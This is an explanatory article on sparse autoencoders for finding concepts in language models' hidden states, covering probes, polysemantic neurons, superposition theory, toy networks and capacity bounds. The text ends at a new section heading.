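# Sparse autoencoders for finding concepts in language models without labels

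## Background: finding concepts in hidden states without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can understand. It expresses each state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set that it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, a property of the text that a person could name, such as "is about tennis". Advocates argue that the method needs no examples labelled with the concepts, that it suits language models because they store concepts sparsely, with only a few in play at any moment, and that it scales because both the data and the training are automatic. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by taking it apart.

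### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state or, in many papers, its activation vector. A hidden state has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, an early language model from Google, and 512 in Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in this research. Each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own results to it, so a hidden state taken from that stream contains the combined results of the layers so far.

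The 768 numbers are unlabelled, and a list of the concepts behind them would be useful. A "feature" here is a property that the model itself represents, which may or may not match a concept that people have a word for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, mentions possible uses such as watching for when a particular feature appears, turning a feature up or down to change the model's behaviour, and showing that the model relied on a given property of the text to produce an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious hope, called enumerative safety, that a complete list of a model's features would let people guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive its users.

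Labelled methods make it hard to find every concept in a model's hidden states. The standard labelled method is the linear probe. To find out whether hidden states carry the concept "is about tennis", a researcher collects passages, labels each one as being about tennis or not, and runs the model on them. The researcher then fits a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot x + c$ is positive for hidden states $x$ from tennis passages and negative for the rest. If the classifier also works on new passages, the hidden states carry the information, and $w$ gives a direction for it. Probes are easy to train and check, but a researcher has to think of each concept and find examples of it before using one.

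Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, note that probing can only test whether a model has learned structure that researchers already have in mind. Searching BERT without labels, they found a direction for a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Researchers would probably not have thought to write a probe for this pattern. Among the 200 tokens that activated the direction most strongly, 95.5% fitted the pattern at layer 10 and none did at layers 4 and 6, so the model seems to assemble the pattern over successive layers.

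Yun and colleagues also found, without labels, a direction that responds to the word "left" when it is a verb. A classifier that used only the strength of this direction told the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a version of BERT trained on labelled grammar. This result covers one word, and they picked the direction after looking at it, so it shows that a direction found without labels can be this precise, but not that such directions usually are.

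### Neurons and principal components

The model's neurons are the obvious place to look for a list of its concepts. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, contains a small network called an MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could list the concepts by checking what activates each neuron.

Bricken and colleagues studied a deliberately small model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Many of the model's other neurons were also hard to interpret. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored neurons and sparse autoencoder directions on a 14-point scale of interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn could not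 form even a hypothesis about what it represented.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. But neurons can mix concepts without superposition, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on only for the first concept, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron turns on for the first two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will tend to produce the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.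 The team had tried to build models with clean neurons by forcing very few of them to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. That persuaded them to leave the model as it is and decompose its hidden states afterwards.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an old statistical method for decomposing vectors. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a hidden state of 512 numbers yields at most 512 components, however many concepts the model stores. Because the components must be perpendicular, they also can't include both the model's direction for "tennis" and its direction for "golf" if the two lie close together.

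### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

The way around both restrictions came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field noted that PCA on photographs of natural scenes gives patterns spread over the whole image, unlike those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They instead looked for 192 patterns that could rebuild patches of 16 by 16 pixels with few patterns active at once, by minimising an objective that penalised both reconstruction error and activity spread over many patterns. This produced small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that real cells prefer, with an error of 10% of the image variance. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) studied codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, the case that matters most for language models.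 Arora, Li and colleagues applied the idea to words in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They argued that the single vector a program learns for "tie" is roughly a sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act, weighted by how often each sense occurs. They recovered such senses from about 2,000 shared "discourse atoms", using at most five per word. Yun and colleagues then moved from fixed word vectors to the hidden states of BERT, where a word's vector changes with its context. All these methods solved a new optimisation problem for every vector they decomposed. In Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge replaced that step with a single pass through a one-layer network. Somewhat to their surprise, the network recovered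 the directions they had built into artificial data, but it gave unclear results on a small language model. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* also reported that the technique struggled on real models at first. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues got it to work on language models in 2023.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple network to the older solvers partly because it can handle billions of training vectors. They also worried that a powerful solver might find structure that the language model itself cannot access. Recovering a sparse code exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the model's next layer certainly does not do it. A network with one layer of weights and a simple cut-off has about the same computational power as the model's own MLP layers.

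In their version, the network takes a hidden state $x$ of $n$ numbers and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset $b_d$ from the hidden state, multiplies the result by an $m \times n$ matrix $W_e$, and adds $m$ constants $b_e$. ReLU then sets every negative number to zero. The output $f$ contains $m$ numbers, one for each unit of the autoencoder. These units are called latents, and $f_i$ is how strongly latent $i$ is active. (Many papers call the units features, which makes it harder to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from what the language model represents.) The second line is the decoder. Column $i$ of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by its strength, sums the results,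 and adds $b_d$ back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and its size $m$ is normally larger than $n$.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths of all the latents multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy its input perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the copy would teach us nothing. Every direction $d_i$ must also have length 1. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point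 out, training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer. Doubling a direction and halving the strength of its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's share of the penalty.

In an example small enough to work through by hand, the hidden state has two numbers, $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, and the autoencoder has three latents, with $b_d = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder constant | Direction | Value before ReLU | Strength |
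|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | −2.4 + 1.6 = −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.5) | −5.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 + 4 − 5.1 = 1.9 | 1.9 |

Only latent 3 is active, so the reconstruction is $1.9 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.14,\ 1.52)$. It differs from the hidden state by 0.06 and 0.08, so the squared error is 0.01. The penalty is $0.1 \times 1.9 = 0.19$, and the loss is 0.20.

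Latents 1 and 2 could have rebuilt the same hidden state exactly, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6. The error would then be zero, but the penalty would be $0.1 \times 2.8 = 0.28$. The description with one active latent is slightly less accurate, but the sum of its error and penalty is lower. With $\lambda = 0$, the exact description would have the lower total.

For $x = (2,\ 0)$, the encoder gives 2 for latent 1, −4 for latent 2 and −0.1 for latent 3, so only latent 1 is active and the reconstruction is perfect. Direction 3 overlaps with direction 1, so projecting $(2,\ 0)$ onto direction 3 gives 1.2, which could wrongly suggest that its concept is present. Latent 3 stays inactive because its encoder weights differ from direction 3 and the constant −5.1 acts as a threshold. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained autoencoders, where latents with similar directions had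 encoder weights tilted away from one another. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used one matrix for both the encoder weights and the directions, which halves the memory but prevents the two from differing.

### What the training target is

Supervised training needs inputs paired with correct answers that somebody has supplied. A sparse autoencoder is self-supervised because the correct answer for each input $x$ is $x$ itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the same method unsupervised because it requires only unlabelled hidden states. The loss has no term for concepts, meaning, or the language model's subsequent output.

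Because sparse autoencoders need no labels, their training data are easy to collect. Bricken and colleagues ran their small language model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the vectors of neuron activations for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these vectors and trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of them. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million vectors, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

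People still choose the text, the layer, the size of the dictionary and the value of $\lambda$. The choice of text matters even though the text is collected automatically, because nothing in training pushes the autoencoder to learn a latent for a concept that never occurs in the text. The method therefore needs no labels, but it does need examples of each concept it is to find.

Two numbers usually describe the outcome. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. In the example above it is 1. Explained variance is the share of the variation in hidden states that the reconstructions reproduce:

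$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state and both sums run over the same large sample. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 and lowers explained variance with it. When Cunningham and colleagues plotted one against the other they got a smooth curve without a bend that would mark a natural stopping point, and they took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up a hidden state. It does mean that how many concepts an autoencoder reports in a given token depends partly on a setting that the researcher chose.

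Neither number measures whether the missing part matters to the model. A more direct check is to replace the real hidden states with the reconstructions and run the rest of the model. At layer 2 of Pythia-70M, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40. The two numbers also don't measure whether people can make sense of the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would, found none they trusted, and instead combined several measurements with their own reading of the latents.

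### How latents get names and scores

Training gives each latent a number and a direction, but no name. To name a latent, a researcher runs the language model and the autoencoder over a body of text, collects the passages on which the latent is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Yun and colleagues identified unit conversions this way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the observation that dictionaries can hold millions of latents, too many for people to examine by hand.

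Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already used a language model to explain neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied their procedure to latents. They took a fragment of 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines of web text, recorded the latent's strength on every token, and rescaled the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest strengths, along with the numbers, asked it to suggest what activates the latent, and used its answer as the latent's name.

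A second model, GPT-3.5, then uses the name to guess how strongly the latent activates on each token of ten new text fragments. The latent is highly active on five of these fragments, and the other five are chosen at random. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activation strengths. A score of 1 means the name predicts the latent's behaviour perfectly, and 0 means the name does not help predict it.

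Scores in practice are modest. In one of the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the first five latents, which were not hand-picked, include one that GPT-4 described as the letter "W" and words beginning with it (0.55), one for parts of personal names, especially surnames (0.33), one for legal terms and court cases (0.19), and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11). The last description sounds like a concept but does not predict the latent's activations. For comparison, Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a university course page, reports an average of 0.147 for the neurons of one layer in the original work by Bills and colleagues.

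The score depends heavily on how the test fragments are chosen. Most latents are inactive on most text, and a handful of random fragments may contain no activity to predict, so Cunningham and colleagues mixed in highly active ones. Scores were considerably lower with random fragments alone. Using only the strongest activations can also mislead, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning there and show their other meanings at lower strengths. Bricken and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's model Claude name each latent from 49 examples that covered the whole range of strengths, including ten in which the tokens that most activate the latent appear in other contexts, and tested the name on 60 new examples. They also tried weighting the test examples by how often each kind occurs in real text, but this gave high scores to names so narrow that they predict zero activity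 nearly everywhere, because zero is nearly always right.

Testing a latent's name checks which text activates the latent, not whether the language model uses it. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The median automated score went up. Many of the new latents responded to one particular token each, which made them very easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported similar scores for trained and untrained models, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a latent matches anything the language model has learned.

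## Theory and toy networks: why stored concepts would have to be sparse

The main reason to expect a sparse description to match what a language model has learned is an argument about storage. For a model whose hidden states have $d$ dimensions, it goes like this:

1. A hidden state is a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, and each weight is the strength of that feature.
2. The model represents more than $d$ features.
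3. At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of these directions overlap.
4. Reading one feature along its direction therefore also picks up other active features whose directions overlap with it.
5. The resulting error grows with the number of active features.
6. So only a few features may be active at once if the model is to read them accurately.

Premise 3 follows from geometry, but premises 1 and 2 are claims about real models and need evidence. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption about which features tend to be active together.

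Premise 1 is the linear representation hypothesis. If the model has $m$ features with directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and strengths $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the hidden state is

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

where the strength of an inactive feature is zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, defend the hypothesis partly with an old finding about word vectors: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". They also argue from how networks compute. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step. If the feature were stored in some more tangled way, the model would need several layers to get it out. They think tangled storage is generally inefficient, but they present this as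 an intuition, and they list it among their open questions.

The argument for premise 2 is that language models know about a great many rarely mentioned people, places and products. Some of the people, including members of Elhage and colleagues' own team, have names that appear less than once in a million tokens. But a model may not need a separate feature for each thing it knows about. In an example Elhage and colleagues take from neuroscience, four shape features and four colour features are enough to describe sixteen objects. A model might similarly represent a minor politician as a combination of a country, a party and a decade. Premise 2 is plausible, but nobody has a list of a language model's features to count.

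### The noise from a hundred active features

Suppose that the $m$ directions are random and have length 1, and that the model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state with its direction. Turn the axes so that the direction being read is the first axis. The overlap with any other direction is then simply that direction's first coordinate. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average. One other feature at strength 1 therefore adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The errors from $k$ such features are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and together they have a standard deviation of

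$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for language models, this is 0.16 when 100 other features are active and 0.49 when 1,000 are. The feature itself contributes 1 when it is fully active and 0 when it is not. Suppose the model treats a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that stores a million features would make the following number of false detections on a single token:

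| Active features | Standard deviation of the error | Expected false detections among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 |

The formula for the noise does not include the number of stored features, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the hidden state. That number affects only the last column, where more features mean more chances of a false detection. Sparsity matters so much to the argument because a model can store a huge number of features with little added error, but each active feature adds noise.

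Arranging its directions carefully would help a model only slightly if any feature is as likely as any other to accompany the one being read. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the variance of the noise in a toy network as $k/d$ multiplied by $(m-d)/(m-1)$ when all strengths are 1. No arrangement of unit vectors has a smaller average squared overlap than this formula implies. With exactly $d$ features, the factor $(m-d)/(m-1)$ is zero because the directions can all be perpendicular. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.996, so careful arrangement removes less than half a percent of the variance.

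### Toy networks that learn to overlap their features

The arithmetic says what overlapping storage would cost, but not whether a trained network would use it. Elhage and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to inspect completely. Since nobody knows the true features of a real model, they made up their own. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, which they call its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list of strengths $z$ into a smaller hidden state and tries to rebuild it:

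$$h = Wz, \qquad \hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network reads features back along the same directions. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers assign to that feature.

The simplest experiment has five features of unequal importance and a two-dimensional hidden state. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignores the other three, much as PCA would. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions and still ignores the least important one. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

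In an antipodal pair, two features share one dimension but point in opposite directions, so the hidden value is $z_1 - z_2$. When only feature 1 is active, this value is positive, so the reading for feature 1 is correct and the reading for feature 2 is negative, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer of zero. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as the two features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best linear readout never recovers more than half.

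The pentagon needs one more trick, because neighbouring directions in it have a positive overlap of 0.31. A negative constant $b$ can cancel this, and longer directions can make up for what the constant takes away from the feature itself. With a squared length of 1.45 and a constant of −0.45, a regular pentagon gives these readings, numbering the features in order around it:

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Readings of 4 and 5 |
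|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, at strength 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, both at strength 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs a single feature perfectly at full strength, but too weakly when the feature is weak. In the last row, two features are active, but the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs an inactive feature that lies between them. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on only 8% of inputs, so such mistakes add little to the network's average error. At 80% sparsity, two or more are active on 26% of inputs.

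Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and only one dimension to store them in. As the sparsity and relative importance of the features varied, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, storing it opposite the other one, and giving it the dimension to itself. Networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions stored the features in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, so each feature took up half a dimension. To test computation as well as storage, they trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active only 0.1% of the time, every neuron responded to many, and the network still computed useful approximations.

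Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how large the benefit can be in a similar network that replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. Let each feature be active with probability $p$. Perpendicular storage lowers the reconstruction loss by an amount of order $pd$. With the cube, overlapping storage lowers it by order $pd^3$ if there are more than $d^3$ features and $p$ is below about $1/d^3$. For ten dimensions, these conditions require more than a thousand features, each active less than about once in a thousand inputs. If the features are always active and their strengths follow a well-behaved distribution such as the bell curve, overlapping storage can improve on perpendicular storage by at most a constant factor.

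So sparse features make overlapping storage worthwhile, and ordinary training produces it. But in all these experiments the researchers set how sparse the features were, which leaves open whether the features of text are sparse enough for a language model to do the same. Elhage and colleagues argue that they are, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a description of music. But they also write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that the neat polygons are partly a peculiarity of the toy networks, though they expect superposition itself to occur in real networks too.

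### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, ask how many dimensions a model needs to store $m$ features when up to $k$ of them are active at once. They point out that premise 1 often covers two claims. Linear representation is the claim that the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that a linear probe can read each feature back from the hidden state, to within some error $\varepsilon$. A model could satisfy the first claim without satisfying the second.

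With linear representation alone, the reader may use any method, and the answer comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. A number of dimensions of order

$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough for exact recovery. The method looks for the set of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the hidden state, which takes an optimisation and is not something that one layer of a network can do. If the reader must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that at least order

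$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log(m/k)$$

is necessary. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the dimensions needed in one case and roughly quadruples them in the other. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear probe does not change the picture: if such a probe could separate the inputs that contain a feature from those that do not, a linear probe with a threshold could too.

The $k^2$ factor comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ overlaps have the same sign. To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$ in that case, each overlap must be below $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have overlaps of at most about $\sqrt{(\log m)/d}$, and solving for $d$ gives order $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$. The proof of the lower bound shows that no arrangement of directions avoids this worst case. If $d$ is too small, some probe must overlap noticeably with $2k$ other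 features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with exactly $k$ of those same-sign features active pushes the error above $\varepsilon$.

Such an input may never occur. The formula $\sqrt{k/d}$ assumed that overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel, as they would for features that have nothing to do with how the directions are arranged. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound for this case. For any set of $k$ active features that is fixed in advance, random directions allow accurate linear reading with high probability if, ignoring other sources of noise,

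$$d \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. This grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. The gap is large in practice. For a million features, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features by this formula. The construction of Garg and colleagues, which has to cover every possible combination, guarantees only three.

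It would be a mistake to conclude that a real model with 4,096 dimensions can have only three active features, or only 26. Both figures come from sufficient conditions, so the true limits may be higher. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does rule things out, but only up to a constant that they do not state, and without the constant it gives no number for any particular model. Nor is the constant a detail. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that the number of features that fit is roughly

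$$m \approx e^{\,d/(2ck)}$$

when $d$ is large compared with $k \log k$, where the constant $c$ depends on what counts as a successful reading. Put in $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 100$ for illustration. With $c = 1$, the formula gives about 780 million features, and with $c = 4$ it gives about 170. A stricter definition of success can turn an almost unlimited capacity into one smaller than the number of dimensions.

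The claim that a layer can hold "exponentially many" features assumes that $k$ stays fixed while $m$ grows. Elhage and colleagues observe that if each feature is instead active with a fixed probability, adding features also adds active ones, and the number that fits grows only in proportion to $d$. Which case describes a language model depends on whether a model with twice as many features has more of them active on a typical token or only makes finer distinctions among rare ones. Neither $m$ nor $k$ is known for any language model, so the capacity results support the general argument that many features can fit if few are active, but they don't show how few.

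### Does storage have to be sparse?

All the calculations so far treat the active features as an arbitrary selection, but real features are correlated. Some often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", and others rarely do, such as French grammar and Python code. A model that has learned these regularities can use them.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define a measure of interference that takes this into account. For two directions with overlap $\rho$, the effective interference is

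$$I = \rho \times \pi \times M$$

where $\pi$ is how often both are active on the same input and $M$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. A pair with an overlap of 0.5 that meets on one token in a thousand, with an average product of 4, scores 0.002. So does a pair with an overlap of only 0.02 that meets on one token in ten with an average product of 1. And if two features never meet, their directions can overlap as much as they like without interfering with each other's contribution. The sign counts too, since a positive overlap adds to the contributions of both features and a negative one takes away from them.

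This leaves a gap in the argument for sparsity. According to premise 5, error grows with the number of active features, but it need not grow if the features that are active together have perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, with the members of each set always active together, and the network gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions. If those directions were exactly perpendicular, the two sets never occurred together, and each feature in one set pointed exactly opposite to a feature in the other, then a ReLU could read all ten active features without error, even though half of the stored features would be active at once.

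Linear algebra limits how many features can be active at once. If more than $d$ features are active and their strengths vary freely, different combinations of strengths produce the same hidden state, so the strengths cannot be recovered from it. But that limit still allows 4,096 active features per token, far more than "a few".

Even this limit disappears when strengths do not vary freely. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on real word statistics instead of invented features. The true features are known, since each records whether one of the 10,000 most frequent words (leaving out words like "the") appears in a block of 20 text records from Wikipedia. The network must compress these 10,000 yes-or-no values into at most about a thousand numbers and then rebuild the original values.

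They found that interference often helps. The network places "Christmas" near "December", so when a text contains both words, the overlap strengthens the signal for "Christmas". When a text mentions all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't falsely detect it. The benefit is clearest for "Beatles", which the network recovers better in context than on its own in 81% of the test texts that contain it, and hardly at all when no other word is present. The twelve months form a circle, with neighbouring months close together, and a purely linear readout recovers 98% of their variance even though none of their directions is perpendicular to all the others.

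PCA explains why this works. If the strengths of many features follow from a smaller number of underlying quantities, a network can store those quantities and compute the features from them. When the number of quantities is no larger than $d$, a linear reader can in principle recover all the features exactly, however many are active. Prieto and colleagues also show that this solution needs smaller weights, so weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, encourages it. Clusters of related directions are common in language models too, and they are hard to explain under the usual assumption that overlap is always harmful.

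Helpful overlap also has a drawback, because the reading of "Beatles" is partly a guess from the surrounding words, and such guesses fail on unusual combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a model can represent properly only if it can read "Christmas" without help from "December". In one of Prieto and colleagues' networks, which had 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be read linearly, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU to filter out interference. Most of the words that the network could recover therefore still depended on the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. These are also small networks that rebuild lists of words, whereas a language model uses its hidden states for other tasks too.

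Some features are not sparse. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. It learned each city's coordinates, and a linear probe explained 98% of their variance for cities it had not been fitted on. Every city has a longitude and a latitude, so these features are always active, unlike a feature such as "is about tennis". When the researchers kept only the part of the representation that carries the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed only that part, it fell to 22%. A language model could likewise keep a few always-active quantities in their own dimensions and store thousands of rare features in the rest. In the toy networks, too, dense features got perpendicular directions if they were important enough.

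So the argument supports a need for sparsity only in features that share dimensions, vary independently of one another and need to be read accurately. Only a few such features can be active at a time. Many features of text probably fit this description, particularly names and specialised topics. How much of a language model's hidden state they account for is an empirical question.

Latents in sparse autoencoders still interact with one another, even though the method is built on sparsity. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active per token. When the encoder weights could differ from the latents' directions, interactions between latents amounted to roughly 40–50% of the squared size of the reconstruction, counting helpful and harmful ones together. After these partly cancelled,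 a net positive contribution of 15–25% remained. During training, the overall overlap between directions rose while the effective interference fell from its peak, because training mainly separated directions that were active together. Costa and Tolooshams stress that these results concern the autoencoders' latents, so they do not settle how Pythia's own features are arranged, which may be different.

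### Polysemantic neurons as evidence

Nobody can count a language model's features, so Elhage and colleagues rely on polysemantic neurons, which respond to many features, as evidence that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Their toy networks, like real networks, contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to only one feature. The toy networks also predict that rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons. This fits InceptionV1, an image classifier in which polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers, where features tend to be more specific and therefore rarer.

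Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation is enough. If two neurons store two features along the directions $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and $(0.71,\ -0.71)$, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are perpendicular, there are no more features than dimensions, and a linear probe reads both features perfectly. There is no reason to expect features in a residual stream to line up with single coordinates, so mixed coordinates there are not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a given kind of reader must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

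Training can favour neurons that mix features even in an MLP layer, where each neuron passes through its own ReLU or similar function and features therefore have some reason to line up with neurons. In the one-neuron calculation by Bricken and colleagues, the mixed neuron has a loss of 0.69, against 0.82 for the clean one, although no directions overlap. Their attempts to force clean neurons support this, since the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time, a constraint that rules out superposition. The cause is the loss that language models train on, which rewards a vague hint about many tokens over a precise one about few. Squared-error loss, which sparse autoencoders train on, need not have this effect.

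A polysemantic neuron, then, shows that individual neurons are the wrong place to look for single concepts, but not that a layer has more features than dimensions. If the features were only rotated relative to the neurons, a sparse autoencoder would need no more dictionary directions than the layer has dimensions, and interference would give no reason to expect sparsity.

### Sparse storage and sparse recovery

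Even if a language model stores most of its features sparsely, a sparsity penalty would not necessarily find them. The autoencoder is trained only on the model's hidden states, and training selects the dictionary with the lowest sum of reconstruction error and penalty, whether or not that dictionary matches the features the model stores.

Bricken and colleagues also got latents with high interpretability scores from a model whose weights they had shuffled, so sparse, describable latents do not prove that a model stores concepts sparsely. They take no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Even if a model does store concepts sparsely, an autoencoder may not recover them. The compressed-sensing results assume known directions, whereas an autoencoder has to learn the directions from the same hidden states it decodes,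 and this works only under further conditions on the data.

The encoder also takes only one weighted sum per latent and applies a cut-off, so the stricter $k^2$ limit of Garg and colleagues applies to it. A language model has many layers, and Vompa notes that transformers can in principle decode a sparse signal step by step, correcting their estimate each time. A model that did this could keep more features active at once than a standard sparse autoencoder can tell apart.

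## Theory: what a sparsity penalty recovers and what it distorts

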